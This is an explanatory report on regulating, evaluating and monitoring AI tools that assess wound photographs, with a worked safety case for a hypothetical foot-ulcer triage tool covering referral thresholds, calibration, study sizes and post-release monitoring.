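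The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to wound tools yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The final text dropped a plan to remove medical devices from the Act's main high-risk regime. For other high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That list includes emergency patient triage, so a tool that sorts wounds in an emergency department might have to comply eight months earlier than one in a foot clinic.

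The Act also has a grace period, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company could launch a wound classifier in early 2028, avoid significant design changes, and stay outside the high-risk duties for years, although the device rules would still apply.

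### Great Britain

Great Britain still classifies devices by rules from an older EU directive. According to the MHRA, these rules put diagnostic software in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". This includes software that names the condition, provides decisive information for a diagnosis, or is claimed to support a clinician's diagnostic work. Other software is usually in Class I. A tool that labels a wound "infected" seems to belong in Class IIa, while one that only marks red areas might not.

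The rules are stricter for software used by the public, because even an indicative diagnosis may count as a direct diagnosis. An app that displays "possible infection" on a patient's phone could therefore fall into Class IIa.

Manufacturers of Class I devices generally declare their own compliance. NHS Scotland's *Classification of software as a medical device* gives an exception for devices with a measuring function, where an approved body must assess the measurement. A wound-area app could therefore get an outside check of its area measurements but not of its other functions.

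In May, MHRA (2026) published draft regulations that would update the British rules. Critics told HSJ (2026), a health service trade journal, that the draft could subject software that treats a condition to less scrutiny than software that diagnoses one, and could let manufacturers certify some treatment software themselves. If they are right, an app that recommends compression bandages might avoid the independent check required of an app that diagnoses a venous ulcer. The recommendation is more dangerous than the diagnosis if the leg has a poor blood supply.

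### The Welsh appraisal of digital wound systems

Permission to sell a product doesn't establish that a health service should buy it. Health Technology Wales, a national body that advises on such purchases, addressed that question in November 2023 in *Integrated Digital Wound Care Management Systems*. The document covers systems that measure wounds with three-dimensional imaging and send the results to a shared dashboard. It excludes systems based on ordinary two-dimensional photographs, so it doesn't assess most of the software in earlier sections.

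The appraisal found good evidence for measuring wound area from images. Repeated images gave similar measurements, which agreed with those from tracings and paper rulers. The usual ruler method multiplies length by width, which overstates the area of a circle or an ellipse by 27%, because the true area is π/4 of that product. Health Technology Wales cites errors of up to 43% for real wounds.

Depth measurements were less reliable. In one study, repeated measurements of depth were inconsistent, and in two others neither depth nor volume agreed with measurements made with a swab or with the amount of saline that filled the wound. In all these tests, professionals took the images in healthcare settings. No study validated measurements from images that patients or carers took at home.

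The evidence on patient care was thinner, consisting of eight pilot or feasibility studies and no randomised trials. Staff measured wounds faster, but the appraisers couldn't tell whether wounds healed better, and they thought cost savings unlikely at current levels of use. Health Technology Wales' *Digital wound management tools* concludes that the systems are promising but the evidence is insufficient to support routine adoption.

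### Authorised uses and public claims

The FDA publishes the exact use it has authorised for a device like DeepView. A European CE mark shows that the maker has declared compliance with the device rules, but buyers have to find the intended purpose in the maker's own documents. The comparison therefore relies on the Welsh appraisal's descriptions of the measurement systems below.

| Product | Status | Use described in official documents | Public description or claim |
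|---|---|---|---|
| DeepView (Spectral AI) | US Class II, 2026 | An aid to physicians treating thermal burns, alongside clinical assessment | "Day One diagnostic assessment" of healing potential |
| Minuteful for Wound (Healthy.io) | CE marked | Measures the wound and tissue types; stores the assessment | AI measures size and depth and identifies infections |
| Insight (eKare) | CE marked | Same | More accurate and reliable measurement |
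| Wound Viewer (Omnidermal) | CE marked | Same | More accurate and reliable measurement |

The appraisal attributes the claim in the last two rows to this type of system in general. The claim fits the evidence on area but not on depth. By 2023, published studies had examined the measurements of both Insight and Wound Viewer, but none had examined their effect on care.

FDA authorised DeepView to predict which parts of a burn won't heal, and the device's publicity describes the same basic function. FDA also states that physicians should not use the device as a stand-alone diagnostic, and that its outline is not precise enough to show a surgeon exactly how much tissue to cut out. Spectral AI (2026) mentioned neither limit when it announced the authorisation.

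According to MedTech Dive, DeepView's specificity for non-healing areas was 61.2% in Spectral AI's study, compared with 79.1% for physicians, so it more often marked tissue that would have healed. Spectral AI attributes the gap to physicians' conservative assessments. Lower specificity may be acceptable if the device finds more deep burns, but a surgeon who followed its outline too literally could remove healthy tissue.

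Spectral AI also advertises a database of over 340 billion pixels. About 28,000 ordinary 12-megapixel photographs would contain that many pixels, and they could come from a few hundred patients or many thousands, so the number of patients would be far more informative.

The largest mismatch is between two descriptions of Minuteful. Life Sciences Hub Wales' *Innovation assessment digital wound care* describes the app as using AI to "identify infections". The Welsh appraisal describes an app that measures the wound and its tissue automatically, while clinicians record the rest of the assessment. If the app does detect infection, it needs evidence of sensitivity and probably a higher device class. The Hub's description is misleading if a nurse fills in the infection field. A buyer should ask Healthy.io whether the app or the nurse identifies infection.

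The Hub also cites a Health Technology Wales topic report in support of Minuteful, although the full appraisal found too little evidence for routine adoption. Clinicians had used the app for 188,159 assessments by July 2023, but the appraisers found no published validation of its measurements.

### Photographs sent to a general-purpose assistant

A patient who is worried about a wound may send a photograph to a general-purpose AI assistant instead of using a wound app, because it is easier. The answer may be much the same, but the legal position is very different.

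In Britain, MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) says that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A patient asking about an infected toe doesn't change what the developer intended. If the developer advertised or adapted the assistant for assessing wounds, it would probably become a medical device. MHRA's 2026 guidance on transcription software adds that manufacturers should consider what a reasonable user would expect from how they present a product. That could eventually matter for assistants that readily answer medical questions, but MHRA wrote it for a different kind of product.

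The US position is less settled. FDA counts software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, and a phone picture becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) concludes that online AI services which interpret medical images for consumers generally fall within FDA's jurisdiction. This clearly covers a website that offers to read X-rays, but a company with a general assistant could argue that its product isn't intended for reading wounds, even though it can do so. The company could make the same argument in the EU, where device law also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose.

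Intended use is a poor basis for regulating a model that will answer almost anything, though it works well for a thermometer, which does one thing. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* acknowledges that a manufacturer's intent doesn't always determine a language model's output. Such a model may give a confident all-clear even though its developer never had to measure how often it misses infections. That rate varied widely among the general models in the UMass test.

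A company that builds a wound app on top of a general model gets no such exemption. It becomes the manufacturer of a medical device and has to show that the whole product is safe. The MHRA warns that this may be difficult because the company may not have the underlying model's documentation or control its updates.

### Why few incident reports do not show few errors

US manufacturers must tell FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device on sale may have caused or contributed to, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. The number of reports about a wound tool is a poor measure of how often the tool is wrong.

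One reason is that a missed infection often isn't a malfunction. If a tool's label gives a sensitivity of 86%, a tool that misses one infection in seven is performing as described. The harm also appears days or weeks later and looks like the natural course of the disease. By then, few people would think to check the app's assessment of an old photograph. And if the label requires a clinician to make the final decision, a hospital may record the miss as the clinician's error.

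A tool that misses more infections can have fewer incident reports. In an invented example, one tool examines 10,000 infected wounds and misses the infection in 1,000. Clinicians catch 900 of these in time, and the other 100 patients come to serious harm. Users trace the harm to the software in ten cases and report five. A second tool misses 2,000 of 10,000. Its users trace 20 cases of harm to it, the same proportion, but they are busier and report only two. The database also doesn't record how many wounds each tool examined, so nobody can turn either count into an error rate.

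FDA created DeepView's product code in May 2026, so reports under that code can cover only about half a year, and a search by that code alone would miss older wound apps. General-purpose assistants that don't count as devices fall outside this reporting system. If a patient complained to the developer that an assistant had falsely reassured them, device law would not require the developer to pass the complaint on.

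Studies and appraisals record failures that would rarely be reported as incidents. The Isla software's misses in the WISDOM trial are known only because clinicians looked at every picture. The Welsh appraisal describes trouble with very small wounds, very large wounds and wounds in skin folds. In three Singapore studies, users had to correct the wound outline by hand more often on darker skin. Professionals caught these software errors, which a patient alone at home might not have noticed.

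Since June 2025, Britain has required manufacturers to look for problems more actively. They must keep a plan for monitoring their devices after sale and, for some risk classes, write periodic safety reports, according to the consultancy RegDesk. In September 2026, a national commission on AI in healthcare recommended going further, with a staged rollout and continuous monitoring of new tools (MLex, *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026). Monitoring of wound software will find missed infections only if somebody also examines patients whom the tool has cleared.

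## Evidence needed before a tool supports treatment decisions

Examining patients whom a tool has cleared takes staff time, so a hospital has to plan for it before using the tool. That plan belongs in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying safety cases to advanced AI, defines one as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, and other industries, including healthcare, followed. Engineers start the document during design and update it until they retire the system.

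A classifier can be safe in one clinic and dangerous in another, so any argument that it is safe has to be about a particular use. For example, a hypothetical tool might sort photographs of diabetic foot ulcers into "see today" and "can wait".

### Use, users and hazards

The tool is for patients who already attend a foot clinic and whose ulcer a podiatrist has examined within the past two weeks. Between appointments, the patient, a relative or a home nurse photographs the ulcer and answers questions about symptoms. If the result is "see today", the clinic examines the foot the same day. If it is "can wait", the patient keeps the next planned appointment, at most seven days away, and sends another photograph after two days. Clinic staff don't look at the "can wait" photographs, because the tool would save them little time if they did. The tool is not for new ulcers, which need a specialist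 whatever the result.

The worst hazard is that the tool classifies an infected ulcer as "can wait". A tool that scores only infection would also miss a foot that is losing its blood supply. False alarms could fill the same-day appointments and make a patient with a real infection wait. Harm from a medical device can depend on the device, the user, the patient and the setting together (*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, 2026). The manufacturer can't know, for example, whether a clinic has a same-day appointment free.

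NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes England's separate clinical safety standards for manufacturers of health software (DCB0129) and the organisations that use it (DCB0160). Under DCB0129, manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer. The evidence for DCB0129 includes a hazard log, which must track each hazard from discovery through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. NHS England is reviewing the current versions of both standards, which date from 2018, partly because its focus groups found gaps in their coverage of AI and wanted stronger monitoring after launch.

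ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In June 2026, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning. The final draft of that guidance advises manufacturers to set their acceptance criteria at the start, because test results could otherwise influence the criteria. For example, a team that measures a sensitivity of 86% can easily convince itself that 85% is enough. The guidance excludes large language models and generative AI, so it probably doesn't cover a multimodal model such as Infection-Reasoner.

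### From photograph to delayed treatment

A missed infection harms the patient only if several things go wrong in turn, and each step is a chance to stop it.

| Step | What can go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | The infection causes warmth or pain but no visible change, or the picture is blurred, old or of a dressing | Symptom questions; a quality check; a second picture from another angle, which could expose a photographed printout |
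| Score | The model gives an infected ulcer a low risk | A low referral threshold; deferral of unfamiliar pictures |
| Message | The patient takes "can wait" to mean "not infected" | A message that gives the date of the next check and lists warning signs |
| Wait at home | The infection spreads and nobody looks | Another photograph after two days; a phone line with a person on it |
| Appointment | The patient misses it or the clinic cancels it | A daily list of overdue patients, and a call to each |
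| Examination | The podiatrist sees the earlier "can wait" and looks less carefully | The podiatrist records the findings before seeing the tool's answer |

A correct "see today" result also needs a safeguard in case nobody responds to it. In the WISDOM trial, one in four flagged photographs had no response within 24 hours, so an unanswered flag should pass to a second named person at a fixed time.

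Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates can underestimate how many infections they all miss, because they tend to fail on the same feet. A numb foot with a poor blood supply, for example, may neither redden nor hurt. Suppose the model misses 14% of infected ulcers, and the symptom questions and the second photograph each miss half when tested separately. Multiplying these rates suggests that all three miss 3.5% of infections. But if the questions and the second photograph each miss 80% of the infections that reach them, the figure is 9%. The clinic therefore has to test the whole chain on the same patients, as well as each safeguard separately.

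### The referral threshold

Let p be the chance that an ulcer is infected, C the cost of a needless referral, and M the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm from leaving an infection until later. A referral is needless only if the ulcer is uninfected, so referring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Referral is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × C

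which rearranges to

p > C / (C + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, the referral threshold is a risk of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. For a patient with an 8% risk, the expected harm of waiting is equivalent to 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 needless referrals and that of referring is 0.92, so the clinic should see the patient. At a 3% risk, the expected harm is 0.57 for waiting and 0.97 for referring, so the patient can wait.

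The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the relative harm implied by a threshold. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk, regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, the 20% threshold in the Edinburgh simulation implies that a missed infection is only four times as bad as an unnecessary examination. Few surgeons would probably agree with that figure.

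M depends on the clinic as well as the disease, since an infection seen after three weeks does more harm than one seen after two days. If a clinic lengthened the wait until M reached 99C, the threshold would have to fall to 1%. C rises when same-day appointments are scarce or the journey is long. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can hold different thresholds. Someone who has already lost a leg, for example, may well want a lower threshold. The developer shouldn't set the ratio of M to C alone.

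A tool also has to lead to better decisions than treating everyone or treating no one. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* makes this comparison for each of its classifiers, which screen for opioid misuse. The same comparison is possible for the 120 wounds at UMass, 28 of them infected, if one missed infection counts as much as 19 needless referrals.

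| Policy | Infections missed | Needless referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 28 | 0 | 532 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 18 | 227 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 15 | 129 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 33 | 109 |
| Refer everybody | 0 | 92 | 92 |
| Infection-Reasoner | 4 | 12 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Three of the models do worse than referring every patient. Infection-Reasoner, by far the most accurate, does only slightly better than that policy, and would do worse if a miss were more than 20 times as bad as a needless referral. One more or one fewer miss changes a model's total by 19, so the order of the last three rows means little.

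Published studies usually express this comparison as net benefit per patient:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. At t = 5%, each false alarm subtracts one nineteenth of what a detected infection adds to net benefit. Infection-Reasoner's net benefit is 0.195, compared with 0.193 for referring everyone.

### Calibration

The rule compares p with the threshold, so the tool's score has to be a real probability. A model is calibrated if about 5% of the ulcers it scores at 5% turn out to be infected, and likewise at every other score. AUC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all of a calibrated model's scores by five would leave its AUC unchanged, but an ulcer with a true risk of 10% would then score 2%, and the patient would wait.

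A calibrated model can also lose its calibration when it moves to another clinic. If infected and uninfected ulcers look the same in both places and only the prevalence differs, then

true odds = odds from the score × (odds of infection in the new clinic / odds of infection in the old one)

Suppose developers calibrate the tool in home care, where 5% of ulcers are infected (odds of 1/19), and a specialist clinic where half are infected (odds of 1) starts using it. The odds of infection are 19 times higher at the clinic, so an ulcer that scores 5% there has true odds of 1/19 × 19 = 1, or a 50% risk. Relying on the score would leave these patients at home even though about half of them are infected. A tool calibrated on a half-infected collection and moved to home care would overestimate the risk and send many uninfected patients to the clinic.

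Developers can correct the scores by comparing them with examination results from local patients. The low scores matter most and take the most patients to check. If 200 ulcers score below 5% and seven of them are infected, the observed risk is 3.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7% to 7.0%, so the true risk could still be above 5%. Developers also have to check the scores separately for light and dark skin, because a model that overlooks redness on dark skin would understate the risk for those patients, and the error might not show in the average.

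A multimodal model that answers only "infected" or "uninfected" gives no probability of infection. A developer could run it 20 times on each photograph and count the answers, but a model may give the same wrong answer all 20 times. The developer would need to check the counts against examinations, as with any other score.

### How many infected ulcers a study needs

If a tool's true miss rate is r, the chance that it misses none of n infected ulcers is (1 − r)^n. The highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

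(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which works for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications.

A study can show that a tool misses no more than 2% of infections if it includes 3/0.02 = 150 infected ulcers, each from a different patient, and the tool misses none of them. If 5% of ulcers are infected, the study needs 150/0.05 = 3,000 ulcers in all. Someone has to examine each of the 3,000 feet within about a day of its photograph.

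Even 3,000 ulcers are probably too few. If the tool misses a single infection, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the study would need 237 infected ulcers instead of 150 to keep that bound below 2%. A tool with a true miss rate of 1%, well within that limit, has only a 22% chance of missing none of 150 infected ulcers. For a roughly 80% chance of showing that such a tool meets the limit, the study needs about 1,000 infected ulcers, with up to 12 misses allowed. At 5% prevalence, that means 20,000 ulcers in total.

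Recruiting in specialist clinics is cheaper because more of the ulcers there are infected. If half are infected, 300 ulcers are enough to provide 150 infections. But patients tend to reach these clinics with more advanced infections, which are easier to see, so the measured miss rate would probably be lower than the rate in home care. A reasonable compromise is to take most of the infected ulcers from several clinics and add a smaller group of home-care patients, all of whom get an examination. The bound for people with dark skin requires 150 infected ulcers from that group.

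*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several probabilities from the rule of three compounds their pessimism. Multiplying the worst-case figures for each safeguard in the hazard chain would therefore overstate the risk if the safeguards failed independently. But they probably fail together, and ignoring that understates the risk. Nobody can say in advance which error is larger, which is another reason to test the whole chain.

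### Deferral, symptoms and repeat photographs

A tool should be able to decline to assess a photograph, such as when the score is close to the threshold or the photograph is unlike its training data. Flagging borderline scores isn't enough without a check for unfamiliar photographs, since the verification gate in the Korean staging application rejected two real injuries with high confidence.

Leaving deferred cases out of the calculation can inflate a tool's reported sensitivity. Suppose that, of 50 infected foot ulcers, the tool flags 33, clears two and defers 15. Without the deferred cases, its sensitivity is 33 of 35, or 94%. If nurses then judge the other 15 from the same photographs, with the 64% sensitivity that Lathan and colleagues found for surgical wounds, they catch about ten, and the service catches 43 of 50 in total (86%). If clinic staff examine all 15 in person and recognise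 every infection, the total is 48 (96%). Deferred patients therefore need an examination, or at least a phone call. The screen should read "not assessed", because users may take a blank for an all-clear. If nobody has opened the case by a set time, its status should change to "see today".

A fixed rule outside the neural network should return "see today" whenever the patient reports fever, pus or spreading redness, whatever the image score. The absence of these symptoms should not override the score, because, as Lysnychka and colleagues explain, a foot can be infected without pain or fever. A skipped question should prompt a call and never count as "no".

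If the errors of the image model and the questions are independent, then

combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − image sensitivity) × (1 − question sensitivity)

combined specificity = image specificity × question specificity

If the image has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 87%, and the questions have invented values of 70% and 84%, the combination has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 73%. It misses far fewer infections but doubles the false alarms. The override is worthwhile if the patients it adds, those with symptoms and a reassuring picture, have a risk of infection above the 5% threshold. Among 1,000 ulcers with 5% infected, it would add about five infected patients and 132 uninfected ones, a risk of 3.6%, so it would not be worthwhile. If 10% of the ulcers were infected, the risk would be about 7% and it would be.

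A clinic therefore has to choose carefully which symptoms justify an override. Fever and pus easily should. Mild soreness may not, although Lysnychka and colleagues treat new pain in a numb foot as a possible sign of deep infection.

The photograph taken after two days allows time for an infection to become visible. It also lowers M, because an infection missed on Monday can still be detected on Wednesday. However, each extra photograph adds another chance of a false alarm. At a specificity of 87%, a patient with a healthy ulcer who sends three photographs has up to a 34% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.87³, if the errors are independent). Some patients who receive false alarms will stop sending photographs.

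### Standards for reporting studies

Three reporting guidelines match the stages of testing such a tool. For the accuracy study, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out the minimum that authors should report. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes the tool's intended use and its place in a new or existing workflow. For a "can wait" result, authors would have to state how long the wait is and whether anyone else looks at the picture.

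DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the first small studies in live care, with 17 AI-specific reporting items and ten general ones. A pilot at this stage should show whether patients can take the photographs, how often staff overrule the tool and what happens when they do. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, whose reports should include the software version, how researchers handled poor-quality inputs, and any analysis of the tool's errors.

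None of the three sets a pass mark. A study with 28 infected wounds and labels assigned from photographs could meet every item on the STARD-AI checklist and still be too small and have weak labels. But complete reporting makes these faults easy to find. If the Chengdu study had published one consistent table of errors, readers wouldn't have two different figures for its sensitivity.

### Evidence demands by use

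The "can wait" tool needs so much evidence because nobody checks its all-clears. Other uses need less, or a different kind.

| Use | Worst error | Evidence before routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a wound | A growing wound looks stable in the record | Agreement with tracings across phones, skin tones and photographers, including patients at home |
| Prioritising, with staff reviewing every picture | Staff reach an infected wound later | Accuracy against examination at outside hospitals; proof that staff see flagged patients sooner |
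| Prioritising, with nobody reviewing "can wait" | Nobody sees an infected wound | The same, plus the 2% bound, local calibration, a pilot of the whole pathway, and a randomised trial of time to treatment |
| Diagnosing | Confusion of two conditions with conflicting treatments | Labels from blood-flow tests, biopsy or examination; error counts for each pair of conditions; clinicians' accuracy with and without the tool |
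| Recommending treatment | Compression of a leg with too little blood, or no antibiotics for a spreading infection | A randomised trial of healing, amputation and drug harms; fixed rules that block known dangerous advice |

The evidence a tool needs depends on how the clinic actually uses it. *Advances in the application of artificial intelligence-driven multi-modal imaging technologies*, a 2026 review, describes software that tracks an ulcer's area and supports a decision to escalate treatment when healing stalls. A clinic that relied on it for this would be using measurements to prioritise patients, so showing that they agree with a tracing would no longer be enough. NICE, England's health technology assessor, groups digital tools by type and asks for evidence proportionate to each type. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* recommends that approach as a model for regulating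 AI.

Sepsis software, which hospitals have used for longer, shows why accuracy in the developer's own tests isn't enough. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, hospitals had widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before an independent test found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The review reports better results for another system, TREWS. When clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when alerts went unaddressed. However, staff may respond faster to some kinds of patient than to others. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of the alert from those differences, but a randomised trial could.

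One useful way to test treatment advice is to define dangerous recommendations in advance and count how often the tool makes them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* for the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. They defined four unsafe decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. Clinicians had made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. After they retrained the software with a penalty for each unsafe choice, it recommended 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians had made.

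The improvement is modest, and the figures come from the data used for training. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may also have had good reasons for their decisions that the records don't show, and no patient received the software's recommendations. A penalty only makes bad advice rarer. For its simplest hazards, a wound tool could also use fixed rules, such as blocking any recommendation of compression until a nurse has entered the ankle pressure.

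### Monitoring after release

Once the foot ulcer tool is in use, the clinic should examine a random sample of the patients it labels "can wait" within a day or two. Suppose 5% of ulcers are infected, specificity is 80% and the tool misses 2% of infections. Out of every 1,000 patients, it would label 760 uninfected patients and one infected patient "can wait", so a sample of 300 from this group would contain 0.4 infections on average. If an update or a new kind of phone raised the miss rate to 20%, the average would be 3.9.

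A clinic could agree in advance to suspend automatic all-clears if it found two or more infections among 300. This rule would give a false warning about 6% of the time and detect the tenfold rise about 90% of the time. It would usually miss a smaller rise, such as from 2% to 4%, which could be detected only by pooling results from many clinics.

The clinic can collect other warning signs from its own records, such as changes in the share of cases flagged or deferred, by skin tone and phone model, and hospital admissions soon after a "can wait" answer. It also needs to know which software version produced each answer. An update should pass the original test again before it reaches patients, because a newer version can be worse. Complaints and injury reports are harder to interpret. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* mentions TruDi, a surgical device whose users reported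 wrong locations and patient injuries after it gained AI functions, but the reports did not identify AI as the cause.

These examinations need funding. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the British commission on AI in healthcare wants contracts to state what the manufacturer and the healthcare provider will each do after launch, so that the whole burden doesn't fall on frontline staff. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the government had accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations by early October 2026. The regulator has also invited applications for a test programme on monitoring AI devices already in use.

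### Patients with no specialist

Studies of thousands of ulcers take years. Critics of strict requirements can fairly argue that many patients have no foot clinic and would otherwise rely on a worried relative. For these patients, a tool that catches 86% of infections could be far better than nothing, even though it would fail the 2% bound by a wide margin.

Whether a tool reduces the number of untreated infections depends on how people act on its results. Suppose 50 people in a remote district have infected ulcers, and 25 of them would seek care without the tool. If the tool wrongly clears 14% of those 25 and they all believe it, three or four stay at home. It flags about 21 of the other 25. If half of those 21 travel to a clinic, the number who get care rises from 25 to about 32. But if the clinic is a day away and fewer than one in six of them make the journey, more infections go untreated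 than with no tool.

In this example, all of the harm to infected patients comes from the all-clears. A version that could only raise an alarm, and otherwise repeated the same advice about warning signs, would bring the number who get care to about 36 if half of the flagged patients travelled. It could reasonably go into use on much weaker evidence if its developers had measured how often it raised false alarms, each of which may cost someone a day's wages. Some users would still be reassured when it raised no alarm, so the developers would also have to study whether people delayed care after using it.

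The argument for access is much weaker for a tool that tells people they can wait. Most of the safeguards in the hazard chain are people, such as a nurse who phones or a podiatrist who examines the foot the following week. Where they are missing, M is larger and the threshold should be lower, so the tool has to be more accurate than it would need to be in a city hospital.

The commission proposes staged authorisation as a middle way. As described in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new models would start under close supervision and tight limits, which would be relaxed based on results in practice. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) also rejects the choice between regulation and innovation, and argues that much innovation can't happen without institutions that people trust. Staged release suits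 the foot ulcer tool well, since clinics could examine every "can wait" patient at first and fewer as the evidence grew. It does less for a district that has no specialists to provide close supervision. Such a district might gain more, for now, from a podiatrist on a video call. Lysnychka and colleagues cite remote monitoring of foot ulcers during the COVID-19 pandemic that improved access and had outcomes comparable to those of usual care.
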